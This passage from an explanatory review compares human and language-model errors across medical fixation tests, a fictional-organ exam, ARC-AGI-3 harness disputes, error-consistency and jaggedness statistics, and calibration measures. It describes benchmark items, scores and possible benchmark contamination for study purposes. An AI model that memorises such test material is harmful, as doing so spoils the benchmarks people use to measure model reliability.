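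Much the same team retested the questions in January 2026. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%. Neither its score nor those of three other reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast) differed significantly from the physicians' average. GPT-5.1 avoided the forehead answer. The physicians' average comes from only five people and has an uncertainty range of 55% to 75%, so the retest is stronger evidence that the models match physicians than that they outperform them. Kim and colleagues had put the questions online, so the questions may have been in some of the newer models' training data.

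Shidara and colleagues then looked at the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians got wrong. The physicians averaged 36% on these questions, while the top five models clearly got 55% to 70% of them right over repeated runs. The researchers suggest that these models may be less prone than people to the Einstellung effect.

The way they chose the 20 questions makes this comparison unfair. Suppose all 100 questions were equally hard, and each physician had a 66% chance of getting any one of them right. The chance that at least three of the five would miss a given question is

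10 × 0.34³ × 0.66² + 5 × 0.34⁴ × 0.66 + 0.34⁵ ≈ 0.22

So we would expect about 22 such questions through bad luck alone, and the physicians would average about 35% on them. The real figures, 20 questions and 36%, are nearly the same. These questions may therefore have been no harder for physicians than the rest, and five other physicians might get about 66% of them right, much like the models. A fairer test would choose the questions using one group of physicians and then compare the models with a different group.

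M-ARC also has no unaltered versions of its questions. We can't tell whether GPT-4o would have woken a sleeping patient in an ordinary hospital, so we can't be sure that the unusual details caused its error.

### The same patient with a different disease

Unlike M-ARC, the test that Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built in *MedEinst* uses pairs of written cases, with 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases. They started with cases in which the correct diagnosis and its closest rival were almost equally probable. A language model rewrote each case as a patient's own account. It then made a second version by replacing the details that pointed to the correct disease with details that pointed to the rival, and left everything else unchanged. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and found that 96% met all their criteria, including medical plausibility and the right diagnosis.

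Chen and colleagues' main measure is the trap rate, which is how often a model that solved an original case repeated the same diagnosis for the altered version. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 originals. Of the altered versions of those 50, it solves 20, repeats the old diagnosis for 25 and gives a different wrong diagnosis for 5. Its trap rate is 25/50, or 50%. The other 5 errors don't count as traps, so the trap rate understates the model's error rate on these altered cases, which is 60%.

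| Model | Originals solved | Both cases solved | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-32B with added checks | 69.5% | 24.2% | 33.8% |

When GPT-5 had solved the original case, it solved the altered one only 29% of the time (15.8/54.3), repeated the old diagnosis 52% of the time, and gave another wrong answer 19% of the time. In more than a third of its errors, it ignored the crucial symptoms. Repeating the old diagnosis was especially common in cases involving diseases such as pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and early HIV infection, which can look like more common conditions such as anxiety or flu.

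When GPT-5 named one of the two rival diseases for an altered case, it chose the old one 64% of the time, so it did lean towards its old answer. The trap rate of about 50% does not by itself prove fixation, because a model that narrowed each case down to the two diseases and then picked one at random would also repeat its first diagnosis half the time. That model would get the other half of the cases right, though, and GPT-5 got fewer right.

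Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more likely to fall into these traps because they have learned the usual patterns better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fit this idea, but the last row of the table counts against it as a general rule. In that version, Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-32B look for evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and learn from a separate set of cases. It solved far more originals and fell into fewer traps. Some of the gain may come from practice on similar material, but the result shows that a system can get better at ordinary cases without becoming more rigid.

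MedEinst doesn't include scores for physicians. The four physicians judged whether the pairs were sound, which is easier than diagnosing the patients. The chess players who had seen both winning lines greatly overestimated how many of their peers would find the shorter one, and physicians who know what changed in a case may likewise overestimate how many of their peers would diagnose it correctly. Doctors in the studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed also reached the wrong diagnosis after reading a misleading patient history. MedEinst can show that models fixate, but it can't show that they fixate more than doctors until physicians diagnose these pairs without knowing the answers.

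### An organ that does not exist

M-ARC and MedEinst use unusual versions of real medical problems. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) tested models on fictional medicine instead. A physician invented an organ near the heart, the Glianorex, and sketched its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the sketch into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option exam questions from it. The models that took the exam did not see the textbooks, so they should have scored about 25%, the result of guessing.

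The models averaged 64%. Two physicians, who hadn't seen the textbooks either, each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions and said they had been guessing. Griot and colleagues then removed the questions and gave another model, DeepSeek-V3, only the four options. It still chose the right one 46.5% of the time, compared with 70% when it could read the question.

DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning gives some clues to how it chose its answers. In one case, it chose the most specific option on the grounds that specific answers are often correct in exams. In another, it chose the option that sounded most like an exam writer's work. Sometimes it assumed that an invented disease behaved like real autoimmune diseases. It also made up facts about the organ, such as that a certain scan was the best way to confirm a diagnosis. These made-up facts usually led to wrong answers, but occasionally to right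 ones.

Students use such tricks too, so the physicians' near-random scores are surprising. They may have scored so low because language models wrote the questions. Models may write correct answers in a characteristic way that other models can detect but people can't. Griot and colleagues used two different models to write the questions, to guard against the quirks of either one, but this would not remove patterns the two share. The gap between models and physicians might have been smaller if physicians had written the options.

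The models that did best on questions about the Glianorex also tended to do best on real medical exam questions. This could mean that part of a good exam score comes from test-taking skill, although more capable models may be better at both. In either case, this skill would not help in a clinic, where there is no list of four options with one certain to be right. The physicians scored far lower, but they knew they had no basis for their answers. Some of DeepSeek-V3's explanations acknowledged that the disease was fictional, but declining to answer earned no credit, so its score could not reflect this.

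### When one word misleads people too

The paper *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* reports human scores, which MedEinst lacks, but they come from members of the public solving everyday problems. Its 142 participants read very short stories and chose between two endings. In one story, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models reliably choose "warmer". If the soup is on the table instead, the right answer is "colder", but both often still choose "warmer".

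People's answers depend heavily on the choice of food, which should make no difference. When there is coffee on the table, 79% of people correctly say that it gets colder, compared with fewer than 1% when there is stew. The models' answers also depend on such details, and to some extent on the same ones. People probably picture coffee on a table and stew on a stove, and these associations are common in writing as well.

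A follow-up with 70 new people makes it less likely that the low human scores came from carelessness. Participants saw some of the questions twice, and the odds of a wrong answer the second time were about 3.8 times as high if they had answered wrong the first time. Some defended their mistakes when asked to explain them.

A better objection is that some of these answers may not be mistakes. People expect a storyteller to mention only relevant facts. If Ali turns on the stove, a reader may reasonably assume that the soup is about to go on it. In that case, people and models have learned the same convention about stories, and the experiment is weaker evidence of how either would behave in a kitchen. The other experiments could have the same problem, because researchers can easily write an altered problem whose "right" answer depends on ignoring what the wording normally implies.

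Models of modest ability answered most like people. People averaged 71%, and Gemma-4-12b, the model whose answers best matched theirs, averaged 61%. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, and their answers were less like people's, partly because they avoided errors that people often made. Better models may therefore make fewer of the mistakes that people would expect, but this result doesn't show what their remaining mistakes are like.

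### How quickly the results age

M-ARC's main result held for less than a year. Results on a newer test, ARC-AGI-3, changed even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 as a set of simple games without instructions, so players have to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people with no preparation had solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%.

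The scores need some care, because they measure how efficiently a model plays. The formula for each level is

score = (human player's actions / model's actions)²

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, gives the example of a model that finishes a level in 100 actions when a person needs 10. The model scores only 1%. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. A low score can therefore mean that a model failed or that it succeeded but used far more actions than a person needed.

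The Decoder also described a case of brittleness from joint tests with Duke University. Researchers gave Anthropic's Opus 4.6 a custom harness, which is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can see of its earlier work. With this harness, the model scored 97.1% on a game the researchers already knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the skill on the known game apparently came from the people who wrote the harness.

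On the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every model, the best score then rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first figure comes from a revised version of the foundation's paper. The Decoder had reported a best score of 0.37% at launch, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

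Many people saw a much higher score for GPT-6 Astra, 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this score came from a different harness, the Provider Adapter. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so the model can reuse earlier work. A person under the standard conditions would have to forget their train of thought after every move and start again from their notes.

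TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. That comparison changes both the model and the harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Switching harnesses added 37 points to Astra's score, which is more than Opus 5's entire record score in July. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that preserving the reasoning and condensing the history tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

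The 99.9% is still a real result. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responded to OpenAI's July results by calling general settings fair if they are available to every customer and developers report them clearly, but he did not consider a harness designed for the test fair. The adapter score is a better measure of what Astra can do when a developer sets it up well, and the standard score is better for tracking how much models have improved since March.

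It is harder to say how much of this improvement would carry over to other unfamiliar problems. Since March, developers have known what the games are like and could have trained models on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On these, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, although his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

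## Comparisons of which items people and models get wrong

When researchers alter a familiar problem, they choose items where they expect errors. To see where errors occur on more ordinary questions, they can give people and models the same set and compare the answers one by one. They then have to account for agreement by chance, because two accurate respondents will both be right on most questions even if they work in completely different ways.

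### Agreement beyond chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, allowed for coincidence by adapting a statistic that researchers use to check whether two raters agree. They call the result error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two judges agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each judge gets 90 of 100 items right. If their errors are unrelated, we expect both to be right on 81% of items (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree on 82% by chance. If they instead both fail on 5 items, each fails alone on 5 others, so they agree on 90%. Their error consistency is their agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

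| Items that both judges get wrong | Agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 |
| 1 | 82% | 0 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 |

Error consistency measures whether two judges get the same items right and wrong, regardless of which wrong answers they give. If one judge calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a teapot, the measure counts them as agreeing because both are wrong.

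Error consistency also has a ceiling when the judges differ in accuracy. If one gets 90% of items right and the other 60%, they can agree on at most 70%, which happens when the better judge misses only items that the weaker one also misses. Chance agreement is 58%, so error consistency can't exceed (0.70 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.29. A model that is much more accurate than people will therefore score low on this measure even if people make all of its mistakes too.

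Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks, a type of image classifier. Both were right about 96% of the time on ordinary photographs, which left few errors to compare, so the researchers focused on line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. In all three experiments, the networks' errors were more consistent with each other than people's were. Error consistency between people and networks was close to zero on the line drawings and the mixed pictures, which means that their errors overlapped about as much as unrelated errors would. This holds even though a gap in accuracy can lower the maximum possible error consistency.

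### A difficulty scale set by people

Those pictures may have been much stranger to the networks than to people, or the reverse. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, get around this by letting people's accuracy set the scale. They used existing results for 65 sets of distorted pictures, each with one type of distortion, such as blur, noise or low contrast, at one strength. Four people had judged each set. The score for a set is

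score = (average log-odds on the distorted set − average log-odds on clear pictures) / standard deviation on clear pictures

The log-odds of an accuracy p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values near 100%. Suppose people's average log-odds on clear pictures are 2.94 (95% accuracy), with a standard deviation of 0.5. If they get 75% right on blurred pictures (log-odds of 1.10), the score is (1.10 − 2.94)/0.5, or about −3.7. Faded pictures on which people also get 75% right have the same score, even though they look different from the blurred ones. Researchers can then compare models with people on pictures that people find equally hard.

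The scores fell into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near, far and extreme. In the extreme group, people did no better than guessing, so Xu and colleagues left those pictures out of their comparison with models. In the near group, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often chose the same wrong label, as if the distortion suggested a particular wrong object. In the far group, they agreed less, especially in which wrong label they chose.

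Overall, no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other, although several came close in which wrong labels they chose for the near pictures. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers (a newer design) did on the near pictures, but less on the far ones. On heavily blurred or noisy pictures, their error consistency with people was almost zero. A model can therefore fail on much the same items as people when distortion is mild, but on quite different ones when it is severe.

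Xu and colleagues also report that people's vision gets worse gradually as images become more distorted, while models do well on some distortions and fail badly on others. Their scale exaggerates this contrast because it groups distortions by how hard people find them, so people's accuracy within a group is bound to look steady. A scale based on one network's accuracy would make that network look steady and people erratic. The choice of scale doesn't affect the finding that people agree most with each other. But that finding concerns recognising everyday objects, which nearly all adults are practised at, and may not apply to language models or professional judgement.

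### The same mistakes on different puzzles

The most detailed comparison for reasoning uses the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series that led to ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver applies the rule to a new grid. Because solvers draw the whole answer, a wrong grid can reveal which rule they used. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, by LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, analyses 6,261 different wrong grids from a collection of answers by more than 1,700 people. It compares them with 4,166 wrong grids from two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the latter run at three levels of reasoning effort.

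The researchers started with a short program that carries out the correct rule for a puzzle. They showed a language model one wrong grid and had it propose small edits to the program that might produce that grid. They kept an edited program only if it reproduced the wrong grid exactly. This worked for 49% of people's wrong attempts, with about three edited lines on average, and for 51% to 63% of the models'. So around half of the errors by both people and models were close to the right rule, at least in the sense that a slightly altered version of the rule gives the same wrong answer.

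In one puzzle, the solver should colour the odd shape out red and the others blue. A common wrong answer coloured the rightmost shape red, which fits two of the three examples. Choosing the wrong feature in this way accounted for 45% of the human errors and 43% to 64% of the model errors that the method reproduced. People and models also oversimplified. On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, programs that reproduced people's errors were 19% shorter than the correct ones. The same editing procedure shortened programs by only 5% when the target was the correct answer. Among the models, GPT-OSS-120B with little reasoning produced the simplest wrong rules.

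LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors on the same puzzle, using features of the edited programs. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69, where the score is the chance that a classifier rates a random model error as more machine-like than a random human one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The models were more likely to insert an unnecessary arithmetic step, and people were more likely to skip a drawing or colouring step. For the two set-ups that solved more puzzles than people did, the classifiers scored only 0.57 to 0.63, which is not reliably better than guessing.

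People and models tended to fail on different puzzles. People's success rates on individual puzzles correlated only weakly with each model's (0.30 to 0.34). The four model set-ups correlated more strongly with one another (0.49 to 0.82), though three of them were the same model at different levels of effort, which probably raises the upper figure.

These results are compatible because people and models can make the same kinds of errors on different items. The digit-span test showed the reverse pattern. The classifiers compared errors within a puzzle, and the analysis covered only the 56 puzzles on which people and every set-up had made errors, so it provides little information about puzzles that only people or only models get wrong. The errors may fall on different puzzles because people see a grid at a glance, while a language model usually reads it as rows of symbols. A rotated shape may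 therefore be obvious to a person and hard for the model to find.

The kinds of errors people and models make may also be less similar than they look, because the method could not reproduce about half of the errors. If people and models each make peculiar errors, we would expect to find them mostly in that half.

### Looking for human errors in models

A researcher can check whether models' errors fit a theory of human error instead of collecting people's answers. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) includes this problem: Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? In an earlier experiment, 60% of people accepted that it does. It doesn't, because Sally could have a king while John has his queen.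 According to the theory, people treat the first statement as a question with two possible answers. Sally's king matches one of them, so they drop the other too early.

Richardson and colleagues generated 383 problems on which a theory of human reasoning predicts a fallacy and gave them to 38 models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In models that users rated more highly, a larger share of errors were the predicted fallacies (correlation 0.36), though these models were not right more often. Reversing the order of the premises prevented many of the fallacies in most models, and premise order also affects people's reasoning. The study used the theory's predictions in place of human answers, so the comparison is only as good as those predictions are for these problems.

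*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found that models of modest ability answered most like people. Both findings can be true because the two papers measure different things. Suppose people make 30 errors on 100 problems. A weak model also makes 30, including 15 typical human errors, while a strong model makes 5, including 4 typical human errors. The strong model gives far fewer of the wrong answers that people give, but the human-like share of its errors is 80%, compared with 50% for the weak model. Similarly, the ARC classifiers were least able to distinguish the errors of the more accurate set-ups from people's.

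*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex blood-cancer cases. The models had to request test results one at a time over three rounds before giving a diagnosis and treatment plan. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%. Models that requested more of the available information did better. But the models obtained 57% of that information in the first round and only 26% in the last, and often missed the genetic results that determine treatment.

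Braitsch and colleagues labelled the errors of the 17 models that showed their full reasoning, using a taxonomy adapted from work on how physicians think. The most common errors were stopping the search once a plausible explanation appeared, settling on a diagnosis too early, and sticking to a first impression. Invented information was rare, and the researchers conclude that the models fail in ways similar to novice doctors.

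That conclusion goes further than the labels support. Because the labels came from a list of human biases, an error could only be classified as a human bias or left unlabeled. Only 89 of 1,008 evaluations (9%) received any error label, although fewer than half of the diagnoses across all the models were fully correct. In most failures, then, the reasoning looked sound to the grader but the answer was still wrong or too vague. Braitsch and colleagues also base the comparison with novices on earlier descriptions of them, which can't show whether novices would get the same cases wrong.

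Even the evidence that models stick to a first impression is mixed. When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, its diagnosis in the last round was still wrong or incomplete 66% of the time. The model might have stuck to its first idea, or it might have lacked the knowledge to do better. The last round also required a more exact diagnosis, so about half of the initially correct diagnoses no longer earned full credit.

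### How varied the errors are

Two groups can make the same categories of error even though one group's errors are more varied within each category. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this variety in mathematics to help explain why models grade students' work badly. The study collected 224 students' answers to 14 high-school exam problems and 224 answers by language models to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro's mark was at least two points off on 28.7% of the students' answers but only 12.8% of the models'. A second human grader re-marked 50 of the students' answers and always differed from the first by less than two points.

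Mao and colleagues converted each passage containing an error into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages that had similar meanings. The models' errors were closer to their neighbours than the students' were, with an average distance of 0.114 compared with 0.176. The models' errors were best described as 27 tight clusters, and the students' as 6 loose ones. The models' errors were also easier to predict. When a small language model processed a faulty solution, it assigned part of the next step an average probability of about 0.33 if a model had written the solution, and 0.11 if a student had.

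Schneier and Sanders describe nearly the opposite pattern, in which model errors are the random ones. But the two claims are about different features of the errors. Mao and colleagues measured what the errors were like, and errors of a few standard types can still occur on unexpected problems. Their result also fits the ARC study, since people and models can make errors in the same broad categories while people's errors vary more within each category.

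The comparison has a serious weakness, because the model errors were synthetic. The researchers told models of varying ability to answer as if they were students, and this may produce stock mistakes that the models would not make if asked to answer correctly. Language models also did the measuring, and text by other language models may be more predictable to them whatever its content. Mao and colleagues got the same pattern when they repeated the measurements with models from other families, so it is not specific to one family, but it could still come from a bias that all of them share. Finally, the human errors came from teenagers, and specialists who trained on the same textbooks may make more uniform mistakes.

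### Doctors and AI systems on the same cases

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares, case by case, how physicians and five AI systems diagnosed the same 150 primary-care cases. One system, Doctorina, was built for clinical use, and the other four were general language models. The table gives the share of cases in which the first-choice diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis.

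| Complexity of the case | Number of cases | Doctorina | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 97 | 83.5% | 63.9% |
| Level 2 | 38 | 78.9% | 47.4% |
| Level 3 | 15 | 80.0% | 36.7% |

The physicians' accuracy fell as the cases became more complex, much like adviser A's in the example at the start, while Doctorina's stayed nearly flat, like adviser B's. But only 15 cases were at the highest level of complexity, so the results are also consistent with the gap between Doctorina and the physicians being the same at every level.

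All five systems were right on 70 of the 150 cases, and all five were wrong on 8. This is well beyond chance, because unrelated errors would coincide on at most about 2 cases. Doctorina missed 27 cases (18%), and each of the other four systems missed at most 80 (53%), since all five were right on 70. If the errors were unrelated, the expected number of cases missed by all five would therefore be at most 0.18 × 0.53⁴ × 150, or about 2.

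On 7 of the 8 cases that every system got wrong, every physician who answered was also wrong. Some of these cases may be very hard, and others may lack a crucial detail or have a debatable reference diagnosis. But at least one of the general models was right on 19 of the 27 cases that Doctorina missed.

### Errors that models share with each other

Language models, like image networks, tend to fail together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

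Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models shared more of their errors when they came from the same company, were similar in size or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and designs differed. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection. Shared errors also distort tests in which one model marks another's work. The marking model gave too much credit to models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

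Random choice is too low a baseline for judging these figures. Exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting, so two students who both get a question wrong will also pick the same wrong option more than a third of the time. Without students' answers to the same questions, we can't tell how much of the 60% agreement is specific to models.

Mistakes in the answer key can also inflate the measured agreement between models' errors. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, cite an audit that found that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets. Suppose that 33 of 1,000 questions have the wrong key and that good models give the true answer. Those 33 answers would count as errors, making up 11% of the errors of a model that scores 70% and 33% of those of a model that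 scores 90%. Two strong models would therefore appear to share many errors partly because both gave the true answer to questions with a wrong key. This could partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy, though probably not why it is high among weaker models.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested failed on the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. If the models had picked among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share varied widely between questions and sometimes reached 100%, meaning that every model chose the same wrong option. Questions on which all 37 models reject the official answer are a good place to look for mistakes in the answer key.

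Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers to legal questions. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were unrelated, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Shared errors therefore lowered the vote's accuracy, though weak models in the group may have lowered it too.

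At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the models collectively know the answers, because 15 people guessing blindly on a four-option test would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

### Asking the same model again

A model may also disagree with itself, because it picks its words partly at random. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates consistent errors from inconsistent ones with a standard formula:

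error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the truth, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is called error-incoherence. Suppose that the right dose of a drug is 100 mg and a researcher asks a model for it twice:

| Answers (mg) | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 120 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
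| 80 and 120 | 0 | 400 | 1 |
| 100 and 140 | 400 | 400 | 0.5 |

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which looks like variance. On the M-ARC medical questions, models often repeated the same wrong answer, which is bias. If a model's errors are mostly variance, the items it fails today will be a poor guide to those it fails tomorrow, and its error consistency with people, or even with itself, will be low. *The Hot Mess of AI* reports that in a synthetic environment, variance came to dominate the error as models grew larger. If the same happened in ordinary use, larger models would make fewer errors, but the remaining ones would be harder to anticipate.

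People are inconsistent too. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera discuss a study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling in which models and human coders repeatedly labelled the same political texts over several months. Most models varied more from one round to the next than the people did, but an open-weight Llama model that the researchers ran on their own computers varied less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the study compared several models with a single pool of people, and say that a fair comparison would need several pools of coders with different training. They also warn that a model's overall accuracy can stay the same in every run while the items it gets wrong change.

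### Measuring jaggedness

All these comparisons are of individual items. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), Google DeepMind's Morris, Altman and colleagues propose a measure for whole fields of ability. They trace the word "jaggedness" to a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which found that how hard a task seemed to people did not predict whether AI could do it. By the proposed measure, a model is jagged to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from people's, so a model that is equally far above people at everything counts as smooth.

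The measure starts with a score for each task:

z = (model's result − people's average) / people's standard deviation

Morris and colleagues cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result doesn't dominate. The list of z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index. With only two tasks, the index is half the difference between the two z-scores. Their example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1:

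| | People's average | People's standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, questions right | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored far above people in mathematics and below them on visual puzzles. Its successor improved mostly on the puzzles, so the index fell. Morris and colleagues use these numbers to illustrate the method, since two tests are far too few to describe a model.

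In this example, a model that answered every question correctly on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47. It would count as somewhat jagged despite having no weaknesses, because people's scores are spread differently on the two tests. The cap can also hide jaggedness. A model that was 4 standard deviations above people on one task and 8 on another would get 3 on both, and an index of 0. As models approach perfect scores on existing tests, the index will increasingly reflect the tests and the cap.

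The results also depend on which people the model is compared with. People who take the AIME are already strong at mathematics, while the ARC scores come from a more general group. If the mathematics comparison used the general public, Gemini's lead there would be larger and its profile more jagged.

Because the index uses only total scores, it can't detect differences within a test. A model that scored 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 would have a z-score of 0 and appear average, even if it mainly solved the puzzles that people find hard and failed the ones they find easy.

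## Measurements of confidence against accuracy

A model that fails on unexpected questions does less harm if it shows doubt when it is wrong. Researchers test whether it does by recording how confident the model is in each answer and checking whether the answer was right. A few have also asked people the same questions.

### Calibration without discrimination

The simplest measure is overconfidence:

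overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

A system can score zero here and still be badly calibrated, if it is too sure of half its answers and not sure enough of the rest. Researchers therefore also use expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 70% to 80% and 80% to 90%. They then find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin and average the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins:

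ECE = sum over all bins of (n_m / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0.10 means confidence differs from accuracy by 10 percentage points on average.

Suppose three systems each get 80 of 100 questions right. System X states 80% confidence every time. System Y states 96% on 75 questions and 32% on the other 25, and its accuracy matches, with 72 right in the first group and 8 in the second. System Z states 100% on 50 questions and 60% on the other 50, but gets 80% of each group right.

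| | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.083 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy without the 25 least confident answers | 80% | 96% | 80% |

X and Y are both perfectly calibrated, but X, like adviser B in the earlier example, doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. For Y, 90% of the right answers have 96% confidence and 85% of the wrong ones have 32%. The right answer therefore has the higher confidence 76.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.85). The two tie 22% of the time, so the AUROC is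 0.765 + 0.11 = 0.875.

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If an answer has a chance q of being right and a system states a confidence of p, its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest when p = q, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the expected score.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training a model to state its confidence. On mathematics problems, one method gave a 30-billion-parameter model an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.023, which means its stated confidence was close to its accuracy on average. But its AUROC was 0.508, so its confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

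### Word probabilities, stated percentages and tone

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from its word probabilities, stated percentages and tone, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compared all of these measures except tone on nine small open-weight reasoning models, using questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge.

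| Measure of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities, whole reply | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Word probabilities, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.622 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Agreement with 100 other attempts | 0.090 | 0.836 |

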